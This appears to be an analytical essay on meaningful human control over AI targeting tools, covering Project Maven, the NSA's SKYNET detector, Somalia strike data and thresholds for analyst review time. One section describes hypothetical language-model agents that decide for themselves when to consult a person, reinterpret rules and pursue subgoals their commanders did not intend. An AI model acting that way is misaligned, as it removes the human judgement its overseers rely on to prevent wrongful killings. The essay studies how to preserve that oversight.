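Most of this debate concerned weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, apply the standard to decision support. They argue that the person's most important role there is to act as a fail-safe, catching errors that the software would not correct. Although a human always makes the final decision in decision support, they argue that this person can't serve as a check without a chance to verify or dissent.

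They model their standard on the ICRC's 2021 position on autonomous weapons, under which people must be able to judge whether a weapon's operation is limited to lawful targets and to intervene if it isn't. Their parallel condition for advice is that the people deciding must be able to assess whether the software's inferences are true, form considered judgements about its recommendations, evaluate the likely effects of acting on them, and filter what it supplies. For the courier phone, the analyst must be able to find out whether the owner really carries messages, decide whether that justifies an attack, consider what a missile would do to his building, and discard the flag.

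Amoroso and his co-authors see lack of time as the main threat and distinguish two sources of it. In nuclear early warning the shortage is inherent, because a missile typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch. Faster detection may not help, since someone must then spend time checking that the software is right. In other cases superiors create the shortage. For example, anonymous sources involved in Israeli targeting in Gaza told +972 Magazine and Local Call that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. These are allegations, but the distinction doesn't depend on them. An army can relieve the second kind of time pressure by dropping its quotas.

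Amoroso and colleagues also explain why a reviewer who is free to refuse a recommendation might still accept it. She takes the blame if she overrides the software and is wrong, but she can blame the software if she accepts a bad recommendation. Superiors who approve the software's flags without scrutiny make refusal harder still. How strong these pressures are in targeting units is uncertain, because the experiments on automation bias come from aviation and other time-critical work, and the military evidence that Amoroso and colleagues cite is anecdotal.

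They propose interfaces that slow people down at high-stakes decisions, a clear division of responsibility along the chain of command, and training that teaches doubt as well as procedure. They would like a treaty to require all this or, failing that, national military manuals. But they don't specify how much slowing or doubt would be enough.

### NATO's model

The NATO Science and Technology Organization's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, released in January 2026, sorts control by when people exercise it (in real time or beforehand), how many people exercise it (one or several) and whether it is direct or indirect. The officer who sets the courier detector's threshold exercises control beforehand, and the analyst who rejects a phone exercises it in real time.

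GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* reports that the group identified 17 methods of keeping control, ranging from design practices to organisational training. The group's "holistic bowtie model" shows how these methods interact. Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI* says that the model links the individual, system, organisational and societal levels, and that the researchers stress that no solution fits every case. An inspector can use these levels to look for the reason an analyst keeps approving merchants. The cause may be her screen, her unit's staffing or a national policy, and retraining her would fix none of these.

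More detail comes from two British defence scientists who drew on the group's draft. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, give its working description of control, under which people can "make informed choices in sufficient time to influence AI-based systems". They break control down into six dimensions, all matters of degree:

- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action
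- the ability to change what the system does, either live or by setting limits in advance
- time to decide and intervene
- understanding of the situation
- understanding of the system, including where its information comes from and how good it is
- the ability to predict how the system will behave and what effects will follow

The NATO group drafted engineering requirements for each. For example, a system must give a trained person "sufficient time" to understand the situation, make a decision and carry it out. The group put "sufficient" and similar words in brackets, for each project to replace with a measurable value and a test. A project can therefore choose values that suit its setting, but it could also set them to match what its analysts already do and declare the requirement met.

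### Objections to the phrase

Critics have called the phrase "meaningful human control" vague from the start. Wood says that Article 36 offered only a "passing conception" of what it required, and Liu and Xu find no universally accepted definition more than a decade later. The United States has criticised the phrase as subjective. The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons now prefers "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which is no more exact. Wood thinks the change was probably made because some states thought the older wording had become too political.

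Vague standards can work. The law requires doctors to take reasonable care without listing every careless act, and courts have worked out what that means through thousands of published judgments. But armies keep most of their targeting reviews secret, so the meaning of "meaningful" human review will probably not become clear in the same way.

Another objection is that some readings of meaningful control require a kind of control that no commander has ever had. An artillery officer in 1944 often couldn't see who was standing where his shells would land, and he couldn't call a shell back, so he never had control if it must continue until impact. Wood similarly objects that some accounts of meaningful control over autonomous weapons are "bans in disguise" because they require supervision during the operation. He argues that people can establish control beforehand by limiting what a weapon may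 attack and where.

Article 36 had already accepted part of this in its November 2013 memo, where it reasoned that a commander should be able to know what else the weapon might hit if the area is small and fixed and the time is short. The two sides are therefore closer than the talk of bans suggests. They disagree mainly about how large the area and how long the period can be before a person can no longer foresee what the weapon might hit.

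Limits set in advance help much less with the courier phone. A commander may know that a valley contains tanks and no school buses, but no boundary on a map separates couriers from merchants who take the same road. Somebody has to investigate the individual. Intelligence officers have always had to ask how an informant knows what he claims, how often he has been right, and whether any independent source agrees with him, so requiring a commander to ask the same about a detector is hardly a new burden.

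*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that "control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micro-manage them. It proposes replacing control with mission command, in which a leader states the intent, sets the acceptable risk and trusts subordinates to make local decisions. This model describes well how a colonel should treat her analysts, and under it she would not have to claim to check every phone herself.

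Mission command is less convincing as a way to treat a detector. Australian doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues cite, makes trust depend on competence at the assigned task, so a commander needs the detector's error record before she can trust it, just as she would under a standard of control. A lieutenant can also notice and report that an order no longer serves its purpose, whereas the detector will keep ranking phones after the armed group has stopped using couriers. Hepworth and colleagues rate several principles of mission command "Yes and No" for machines.

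Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, would focus on developing people's character and experience. They argue that nobody can fully see how a large learned model gets from its inputs to its output, and that no rulebook captures everything that matters in deciding whether to kill someone. An experienced soldier may notice what the rules leave out. In their example, security software flags an unarmed person as a threat, but a human checks the video, sees no weapon, and prevents a tragedy.

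The example is persuasive, but it works because the reviewer had the video, which gave her evidence independent of the software's conclusion and let her check the point in question by looking. An analyst can't tell by looking whether a man who travels between Peshawar and Lahore carries orders or cloth. Good judgement would make her more likely to ask for his customs papers, but somebody must be able to get them for her. Wood and Rebera also describe judgement as a finite resource, which is a reason to limit how many decisions she makes in a shift.

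### Conditions an inspector could check

An inspector who visits the courier unit can watch the screens, question the analysts and read the files, but she can't observe "tracking" itself. The theories suggest five conditions she can look for instead. A unit may produce the paperwork for each condition and change nothing else. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a guide that researchers at the University of Southern Denmark compiled with 49 practitioners and experts, warns of legal and ethical checklists "instrumentalised in support of delivery". So the inspector needs to know what a convincing imitation of each condition looks like.

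She can begin by asking an analyst **what the pattern is and how often it is wrong**. A good answer would be that the software compares travel and calling habits with those of ten known couriers, that about 16 of every 17 flags at this threshold are wrong, and that cloth merchants and reporters are typical mistakes. The analyst needn't recite the rule, which may be too complicated to state. But the less anyone can say about the pattern, the more the decision must rest on other evidence. The error rate should come from flags that someone investigated in the same region, since the AutoPractices Project cautions against assuming that a system trained on one region's data will work in another.

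A training certificate doesn't meet this condition, and neither does a screen that displays "confidence: 94%" if nobody has compared such scores with outcomes. The low false alarm rate on its own would be the most misleading answer, even though it is accurate, because an analyst who knew only that figure would trust almost every flag.

Next, the analyst must be able to **see the evidence for the software's finding and the evidence against it**. The AutoPractices Project recommends that interfaces show the data points that led the software to a target. For the courier phone, those are the trips and calls that resembled a courier's. They don't include the owner's shop licence or his calls to a cloth supplier, because the software searched only for resemblance to couriers. Someone must therefore be assigned to search for an innocent explanation, with access to sources other than the phone records.

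A box marked "contrary evidence: none found" is worthless if nobody looked for any. A list of the software's three main reasons for the flag is useful, but it leaves out any reasons against it. Two reports that agree may both come from the same phone records. The inspector can pick a past flag that proved wrong, have the unit reconstruct what was on the screen that day, and see whether an attentive person could have caught the mistake.

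The **time** condition is easy to fake because time is easy to measure. A unit might disable the "approve" button for two minutes, but the analyst might not use that time to examine the case. Another unit might set no time limit but still rush analysts by expecting 80 decisions per shift. To meet the condition, a unit would have to find out how long trained analysts need to examine a case properly, staff the work accordingly, and let flags wait when too many arrive at once. The inspector should ask what happened on the busiest day of the past year. If the number of flags tripled and the number of analysts didn't, either the queue grew or analysts spent less time on each case.

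The analyst also needs **authority to refuse without penalty**. Her refusal should stop the attack unless a superior overrules her in his own name. That superior then becomes the reviewer and needs the same evidence and time. She lacks this authority if her "reject" button just passes the phone to other analysts until one approves it. If she must justify every refusal in writing but no approvals, she still has the authority but is discouraged from using it.

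Refusing a flag can also harm people, since a courier whom the analyst wrongly clears may deliver the order for an ambush. The unit can therefore hold her accountable for careless refusals, provided that it treats careless approvals at least as seriously. The inspector can look up the last 20 refusals and see what happened to the flags and to the people who refused them. She can also compare how many flags are right with how many the analysts approve. If only one flag in 17 is right and the analysts approve nearly all of them, they are not exercising their authority, even if the regulations grant it.

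Finally, there should be **a record of reasons**, written before the attack. It should include what persuaded the analyst that this man is a courier and a lawful target, the evidence against this, and why she discounted that evidence. It should be detailed enough for an officer who has never met her to read it and disagree. The AutoPractices Project suggests logging the targeting process and keeping something like an aircraft's flight recorder, which would preserve the viewpoints of the people involved as well as technical data.

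A log entry showing that user 14 clicked "approve" at 02:11 records an action but not the reason for it. Choosing "meets criteria" from a drop-down menu adds little, and the inspector should be suspicious if the same paragraph appears in 200 files. Fluent prose specific to one case may not reflect the analyst's reasoning either, because a language model can draft a rationale for her to sign. Even an honest record shows only what she wrote, which may differ from why she decided. The inspector can compare it with the files on phones she rejected. If the files on the approved merchant and the rejected merchant contain the same evidence, the written reasons didn't decide either case.

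## Tracing who judges what, from the training data to the strike

The analyst's written reasons can explain why she approved the courier phone, but not why the army was looking for people who travel like couriers or why this phone reached her screen. Other people settled those questions, some of them months earlier, and she may never have met them. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) cites an estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting, so an inspector who starts with the officer approving the strike is starting near the end of the process.

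She can instead trace one flag through nine steps: defining the category, labelling examples, choosing a proxy, setting the threshold, fusing sources, nominating a target, vetting it, approving it and assessing the result. For each step she writes down who decides, what that person sees, and which errors the next person can't detect. An error that nobody further along can detect gets through no matter how many of them sign off.

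### Deciding whom to look for

Senior officials usually define the category, and they can define it by behaviour alone. In what American officials called a personality strike, the United States attacks someone whose name it knows. In a signature strike, it attacks people whose names it doesn't know, because their behaviour matches what officials expect of militants. Analysts can tell from the drone video whether men are carrying rifles and loading a truck, but not whether this behaviour distinguishes fighters from anyone else in that district. The people killed will match the signature even if it is a poor way to identify militants.

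Donald Bolduc, who commanded US special operations forces in Africa until June 2017, described an even looser category. The Intercept (2019) reported his understanding that, after President Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities in 2017, people there could be lawful targets on four criteria: age, gender, location and proximity to the armed group al-Shabaab. This is one retired general's understanding, not the text of a rule. If he was right, a 25-year-old farmer in a village that supports al-Shabaab could meet all four criteria without having done anything, and an analyst could check each one correctly without discovering that.

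Next, people label the examples from which the software learns. Thousands of them labelled and sorted data for Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that trains software to find objects in drone video. Anyone who looks at the same frame can check a box that a labeller has drawn around a truck. But if he tags a man as a fighter because an old intelligence report listed him as one, the engineer who receives the data sees only the tag. She measures how often the software's output matches the tags, so software that has learned a consistent mistake from them will score well.

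The engineer also chooses the proxy, because phone records don't show who carries orders. Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026), in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, explain why data can't settle this choice. An engineer can test how well software predicts a proxy, but if nobody has recorded the thing she wants to know, she can't test how well the proxy represents it, so someone who knows the subject has to judge that.

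Guo and her co-authors asked 48 students with some training in machine learning to choose proxies for harm to academic performance or mental health from a survey about college life during the pandemic. When the students experimented freely, they tended to start with relevant proxies and move towards ones that the software predicted better. Those who saw recommendations ranked by predictive performance also chose less relevant proxies than those who saw estimates of relevance. The task was artificial, and the researchers had picked the variables so that relevance and predictive performance conflicted.

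Still, an engineer building a courier detector faces the same temptation. She can see the false alarm rate fall, but she has no measure of whether her detector has shifted from finding people who carry orders to finding people who travel a lot. The extra examples that gave the NSA its best false alarm rate may have made the pattern easier to learn without making it a better sign that someone was a courier.

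An officer or engineer then sets the threshold, ideally after seeing how many couriers the detector would miss and how many other people it would flag at each setting. The analyst sees only the phones that score above the threshold, so she can't notice a courier who scored just below it. She also can't tell from a single flag how many innocent people are in her queue.

### From many feeds to one picture

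*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* is an illustrated story about a fictional man called Christo, made by the AI Now Institute and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war. Christo's phone enters an area under surveillance and sends a text, part of which software translates as "launching soon". The analyst doesn't speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. Other software matches the phone to Christo and gives him a risk score of seven out of ten, based on his calls, his online contacts and his movements on hacked street cameras. Seven is the threshold for classing someone as a member of the enemy army. The analyst has three minutes, skips some of the evidence and confirms the score.

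The story is an argument and can't establish how often this happens, but it shows where an error could go unnoticed. Only a translator could notice a mistranslation, and no translator is involved. Everyone after the analyst reads an intelligence report in their own language, and the commander who signs it may not know that a machine translated the text.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, describes such a process as a chain of algorithms that feed into one another, each with its own flaws. Suppose the translation, the match between phone and owner, and the owner's link to the enemy are each right nine times in ten, and the errors are independent. All three will be right only about 73 per cent of the time. A reviewer who sees only a red dot on a map has no reason to think it depends on three separate findings, each of which could be questioned.

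Project Maven does this kind of fusion for the American military. The Pentagon set it up in April 2017 to process drone video, which analysts had been watching by eye. The video came to more than 4 million hours by 2019. Maven's image-recognition models search video and satellite pictures for vehicles, people and buildings. The Maven Smart System, built by the US company Palantir, then combines those detections with radar, text and other feeds on one display.

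Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the agency that manages Maven's models, said that a 20-person targeting team using both parts had outperformed the 2,000-person cell used for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, as Airwars reported in *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). He also said that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets". If 20 people split the review of those decisions over that hour, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

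A detection means that there is probably a truck at a certain place. The operator can watch the footage, compare it with other feeds, and dismiss the detection or nominate the truck as a target. Even judging whether the detection is correct may be hard. According to the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, the project's first models were less than 30 per cent accurate in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. Whitworth has said that more recent models match or exceed people at detection, classification and tracking. Both accounts may be true of their time, but even an accurate detection does not establish whose truck it is.

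### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was aimed at the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. A man named Barakat told the US broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off Barakat's right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

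As far as anyone can tell, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and an engineer auditing the model would count that as a success. But the detection meant the commander had to decide, in the middle of a raid, whether the vehicle threatened the soldiers, and it gave him no obvious help in deciding. Shabibi's account doesn't establish what he could see or what else he knew, so it can't show that he relied on the software for more than a location. Still, if the human observers had really missed the vehicle, it would probably have driven on without Maven's detection.

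In a planned attack, several people would usually share that decision. An analyst nominates the target. In American usage, vetting then checks the intelligence behind it, and validation checks that an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement. The vetting officer may catch a wrong address, but if she reads the same fused report as the analyst, she can't see what the report leaves out. The commander who approves the attack usually sees an even shorter summary, perhaps with a lawyer beside him. The lawyer can advise on whether an army may attack a courier, but he can't detect that the man is a cloth merchant if the summary describes him as a courier.

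Inspectors should therefore count sources of evidence as well as signatures. At Barisha, the ground commander seems to have nominated, vetted and approved the target himself within minutes, so a map of that strike should list his name in three rows.

### Finding out whether the strike was right

In February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and US Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify them. The military later accepted that it had unintentionally killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike that killed him was among those Moore had described.

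Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found none that investigated the technology used in choosing the target. An engineer whose model contributed to a wrongful death might therefore never learn of the death. The agency that manages Maven's models now puts a standard notice on intelligence products made with AI, and copying that notice into the record of each strike would help.

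Assessment can also repeat the original mistake. US Africa Command tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties in Somalia in 2018 and judged two of them credible, according to a document obtained by The Intercept (2019). The document and a former commander's remarks suggested that the command might be classifying all military-age men killed in its airstrikes as combatants. If so, an assessor would count the 25-year-old farmer as a dead militant for much the same reason that the analyst selected him, and repeating such assessments could not reveal that the category was wrong.

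The public now has even less information. By early December 2026, Africa Command had acknowledged 106 airstrikes in Somalia that year, but it had stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm in 2025, as DeCamp (2026) reported in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia*.

### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published an attempt to measure what happened to civilians after Maven arrived. According to The Intercept (2020), Airwars compiles its Somalia records from military statements, local and international news, social media and documents released under freedom of information law. Manson dates Maven's arrival at a Somali airbase to December 2017, so Shabibi compared the two years before that with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the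 article, gives the counts in the first three rows below. The last row is calculated from those counts.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60, or 35 more than in the earlier period. The actual increase was 54, and the other 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but only about nine strikes harmed civilians in the earlier period, so chance alone could produce a gap of that size.

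Maven could have contributed to both changes, since its purpose was to find more targets faster. But shortly before Maven arrived, the Trump administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and at about the same time the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these could have raised the number of strikes and the harm from each. A before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects from Maven's, because it doesn't include Somalia under the new rules without Maven.

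The counts are also uncertain. Airwars' archived summary, *US Forces in Somalia*, gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths since 2007, counting only allegations that Airwars rated "fair" or US forces confirmed. The four years in the comparison alone add up to at least 104, so the comparison probably includes weaker allegations, unless Airwars has since revised its records. US forces had confirmed five deaths in the whole period.

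Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. His figures support that, but they don't show that Maven increased harm either. Palantir told the reporters that its technology was critical to protecting civilians, but gave no figures in the reply that Bot Mutiny quotes. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. A list of those that used Maven would let researchers compare strikes with and without it under the same rules. Monthly counts would also help show whether the rise began with the new rules or only after the software arrived.

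### When an agent interprets the evidence

Maven's image-recognition models find objects, and people are supposed to work out what the objects mean. Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, thinks agents built on language models would take over much of that work too. Such an agent plans how to reach a goal, consults databases or sensors, checks the results and tries again until it judges the goal met. Davidovic argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) that armies can't use these agents to combine battlefield data for lethal decisions and still keep the human judgement that governments promise.

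She starts with Lattice, Anduril's software for combining sensor feeds. She finds no public evidence that it has a language-model agent at its core, and asks what would happen if a similar system did. Suppose a commander says in plain words that a hostage may be on one of several trucks and asks which one. Radar measures one vehicle's speed at 45 miles per hour while a camera tracker measures 38, and the agent decides that both sensors are following the same truck. Three cameras have picked up a little blue, which matches the hostage's clothes. The agent might send a drone for another look, then report the most likely truck with its reasons.

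The commander can accept or reject the answer, but the agent has already decided which readings belong together, which scrap of colour matters and when to stop looking. Somebody would have had to program such goals into older software in advance. Davidovic thinks that when readings conflicted, older software would probably just have displayed the one with the highest confidence.

Davidovic traces the problem to the features that make agents useful. An agent with initiative decides when to consult a person. For example, if its memory shows that shade changed a vehicle's apparent colour last time, it might proceed with less confidence than usual. Even if programmers write a rule for when it must consult someone, the language model interprets that rule. The agent also breaks a commander's order into smaller goals and reorders them as conditions change, so it may pursue something the commander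 didn't intend. Because its memory keeps changing, it may treat two apparently identical situations differently, and an observer can't easily tell whether it made a mistake or had information the observer lacked.

She requires only that human judgement form part of an ordinary explanation of why the army struck one target and not another. She argues that if an agent selected and interpreted the evidence, what the agent did mostly explains the choice.

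One objection is that people exercise judgement earlier, when they design and test the agent. Davidovic accepts that people don't have to decide at every step, but replies that an agent which keeps revising its goals leaves them too far removed from the outcome. Another objection is that people could supervise the agent as it works. She thinks it would process too much, too fast, for anyone to follow without a second agent, which would do its own interpreting.

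Most armies would object that a person still makes the final decision. Davidovic answers with an example. A police officer tells a prosecutor that the accused was seen nearby and owns the right kind of gun, but leaves out a video that gives him an alibi, and the prosecutor charges an innocent man. To explain the mistake, we would look at what the officer left out, even though the prosecutor made the decision to charge.

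The analogy is persuasive about the signature, but it also fits armies without any AI. Commanders have always decided from evidence their staff selected, and the 2,000 people in the 2003 targeting cell must have left out a great deal. Davidovic could reply that those omissions were at least human judgements, made by people a commander could question. That is a real difference, but it means the agent has displaced the staff's judgement more than the commander's. Courts also partly solve her prosecutor's problem by making the police disclose evidence that favours the accused. An army could require the same of the people or software that prepare a target file.

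Davidovic doubts that a ban is realistic, since armed forces are already investing in these agents. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon promises them for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". She proposes instead that governments stop treating human judgement as the main safeguard where it can't work, and develop new tests, including tests of people and agents working together. She also wants stronger technical oversight, with some controls that the language model doesn't interpret, and limits on how far removed human judgement may be from the outcome. The technical controls would weaken her premise that the agent alone decides when to consult a person, because a separate program could force it to stop and hand over its raw evidence before anyone nominates a target.

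### Using agents to look for contrary evidence

The same abilities could help a reviewer. An agent that reads thousands of documents might find the merchant's shop licence, his customs papers and his calls to a cloth supplier, which no analyst with 80 phones to review would have time to look for. Davidovic herself describes an agent that detects a mismatch between a drone feed, a patrol report and an intercepted fuel request, and treats it as important where older software might average it out.

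People miss such things too. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), a review of thousands of military incidents, describes a pilot who attacked a place where there were civilians and friendly forces because he or she had wrongly associated it with a threat. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that some people see AI as a way to reduce civilian casualties, while others insist that it can't replace professional judgement. After the mistaken strike on a school in Minab, Iran, Lawfare blamed the Pentagon's process for selecting targets more than any AI used in it.

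These are reasons to try such an agent, but they don't show how often one would find a decisive fact that a person would have missed. The benefit also depends on the agent's task. An agent told to find couriers may treat a shop licence as irrelevant, or as a cover story. A separate agent could look only for innocent explanations and give the analyst the licence itself instead of a summary, so that she has more evidence to judge. If that agent found nothing, this would be weak evidence against the merchant, since many traders have no licence and many villages keep no digital records.

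### A completed map

Suppose the courier unit adds an agent that combines phone records with other sources and writes a summary of each case. The inspector picks the cloth merchant's file and fills in the map below. In the last column she records whether anyone asked if the pattern is relevant to the question being decided.

| Step | Who decides, and what they see | Error the next person can't detect | Who assesses relevance? |
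|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the category | Intelligence chief; reports on how the group sends messages | "Courier" includes men who carry only family letters | The chief, for couriers in general |
| Labelling examples | Analysts; files on ten men | One of the ten was never a courier | **Nobody** |
| Choosing a proxy | Engineer; phone records and test scores | Merchants travel in the same way | **Nobody** |
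| Setting the threshold | Unit commander; rates of misses and false alarms | The rates come from another region | **Nobody** |
| Fusing sources | Agent; phone records, informants' reports, trade registers | The agent left out the merchant's shop licence | **Nobody**; the agent selects what seems to matter |
| Nominating the target | Analyst; score and agent's summary | Two supporting reports rest on the same phone records | **Nobody**; she checks the score |
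| Vetting | Second analyst; the same summary | The summary omits the innocent explanation | **Nobody**; he checks the number and location |
| Approving | Senior commander and lawyer; a one-page file on "a courier" | The man is not a courier | The lawyer, but only for couriers in general |
| Assessing the result | Assessment team; video of the strike | The missile hit the right phone and the wrong man | **Nobody** |

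Two people considered relevance, but both asked whether an army may attack couriers, and nobody asked whether this man's travel meant that he was one. The unit could give that question to the second analyst, who would need the trade registers and the original reports as well as the summary, and the authority to send the file back.

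## Setting the threshold and the time for each case

The second analyst can look up the cloth merchant's shop licence only if he has time, which depends on how many other flags are waiting. The unit commander largely determined that number when she set the threshold. If she lowers the threshold, the analysts get more flags and a larger share of them are wrong, so each case needs more scrutiny but the analysts have less time for it.

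### Two thresholds for one province

Suppose the army now searches for ordinary fighters instead of couriers, in a province of 1,000,000 people, 5,000 of whom belong to the armed group. The base rate is therefore 0.5 per cent. At any given threshold, the software's sensitivity is the share of real members it flags, and its false-positive rate (the "false alarm rate" in the NSA slides) is the share of everyone else it flags. As with the couriers, these two rates and the base rate determine the precision.

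At a low threshold, the software has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. It flags 4,500 of the 5,000 members and 9,950 of the 995,000 other people, so its precision is 31 per cent. When the commander raises the threshold, the sensitivity falls to 60 per cent and the false-positive rate to 0.1 per cent. The software now flags 3,000 members and 995 other people, which raises its precision to 75 per cent, but it misses 2,000 members instead of 500.

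If the commander later returns to the low threshold to get a longer list, she adds 10,455 people whose scores were too low before. Only 1,500 of them, about one in seven, are members, compared with 31 per cent of the whole list. The average for the whole list therefore makes the case against the added people look stronger than it is.

Dividing the right flags by the wrong ones gives a version of the precision formula that is easier to use in one's head. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate, then:

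right flags ÷ wrong flags = (*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)) × (*s* ÷ *f*)

The province has 199 non-members for every member. For at least half of its flags to be right, the software must flag members at no less than 199 times the rate at which it flags non-members. It flags members at 90 times that rate at the low threshold and 600 times at the high one. An army can do this calculation before it builds anything, if it roughly knows the base rate.

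### How long the queue takes

The table shows how each threshold affects the analysts. Its last row is based on a hypothetical careful reviewer who rejects 80 per cent of the wrong flags and 5 per cent of the right ones.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Flags to review | 14,450 | 3,995 |
| Hours at 20 seconds a flag | 80 | 22 |
| Hours at 30 minutes a flag | 7,225 | 1,998 |
| Precision if the reviewer approves everything | 31% | 75% |
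| Precision after careful review | 68% | 93% |

Ten analysts working eight-hour shifts could review the longer list in a day if they spent 20 seconds on each flag, but they would need about 90 working days if they spent 30 minutes on each.

Review improves a list only if the reviewer rejects wrong flags more often than right ones. An analyst who approves everything leaves the precision at 31 per cent, and so does one who rejects every fifth flag at random. The careful reviewer passes 4,275 members and 1,990 other people, which raises the precision to 68 per cent, but almost a third of the people she approves are still not members. The army might accept that share of errors when deciding whose travel to look into next, but hardly when deciding whom to kill. Her rejection rates are invented, and a real unit would have to measure its own.

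A lower threshold may sometimes be better, because the 2,000 members the higher one misses may go on to attack someone. If a flag only leads to another look at the records, a long list with many mistakes may be reasonable.

If a commander wants the list finished in a five-day week, her ten analysts have 400 hours to do it. They can spend about 100 seconds on each flag at the low threshold and six minutes at the high one. If she believes a proper check takes half an hour, they have time for only 800 flags, and she has to raise the threshold further, find more analysts or let some flags wait. By setting the threshold, the staff and the deadline, she also sets the average time for each case, even if the unit's policy doesn't specify it.

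Suppliers now advertise how little time targeting takes. In March 2026 Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told Bloomberg, in an interview that Democracy Now! rebroadcast, that 50 to 100 people had spent six months planning about 1,000 targets in the 2003 Iraq war. He said that in the operation then under way, one person had done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Assuming 40-hour weeks, the 2003 planning took 52 to 104 hours of work per target. Even working twelve hours every day, the person in 2026 would have had about five minutes per target. These are a vendor's estimates, planning an attack involves more than checking who or what the target is, and other people may have reviewed the results. But one person couldn't both plan an attack and check its target in five minutes.

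### SKYNET and its seven couriers

The NSA's courier detector had a false-positive rate of 0.18 per cent, and later 0.008 per cent, at a threshold that missed half of the known couriers. Popular Science calculated that, at 0.18 per cent, the detector would wrongly flag about 99,000 of 55 million phones. At 0.008 per cent, it would still wrongly flag about 4,400.

Nobody outside the agency knows how many couriers al-Qaeda had in Pakistan, but we can use the formula to calculate how many it would have needed for half of the flags to be right. At the better rate, the detector would have had to catch 4,400 couriers. Since it missed half, the total would have had to be about 8,800. At the earlier rate, it would have had to be nearly 200,000.

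Both error rates also rest on very little data. Among the 100,000 random phones in the test, a rate of 0.008 per cent is about eight wrong flags. With only seven known couriers, the true miss rate could be almost anywhere between 10 and 90 per cent. One expert told SC Magazine that random forests are a good method but that the NSA's training data were insufficient and unrepresentative. Another, Jim Treinen of the security company ProtectWise, warned that such a small set could produce "overly optimistic" results.

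The choice of comparison group mattered too. In early experiments, the NSA analysts' detector had an equal error rate (the rate at the setting where misses and false alarms are equally common) of between 10 and 20 per cent. It performed much worse when they compared the couriers' phones with others seen in Pakistan that had never left Pakistan and Afghanistan, probably because a Pakistani courier is harder to tell apart from his neighbours than from a foreign traveller. The army would have to tell him apart from his neighbours.

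The extra examples sharply reduced false alarms, but the score on another measure got worse. The analysts tested how near the top of the ranking each known courier came when they left him out of the training data. They divided one by his position and averaged the results, so a higher score was better. The score fell from about 1/10 to 1/14 when they added the extra examples. With seven couriers this could easily be chance, but a slide deck that reported only the false alarm rate would have shown only the improvement.

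Even a very strict threshold would not have protected Ahmad Zaidan, the Al Jazeera bureau chief. Raising a threshold removes the people with the lowest scores, and his phone had the highest score of any that travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore.

Another set of NSA slides lists a stage called "analytic triage", so analysts apparently sorted the software's results. In Zaidan's case the innocent explanation was easy to find, because their own slide named his employer. They presented him as a finding anyway, perhaps because his watch-list entry made the score seem to confirm a suspicion. The public could recognise this mistake because he was famous, but nobody would have pointed it out for an unknown cloth merchant with the same score.

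### The Gospel and the supply of targets

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have used two systems in Gaza that raise the same questions on a larger scale. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) deals with buildings and other physical objects, and Lavender deals with people.

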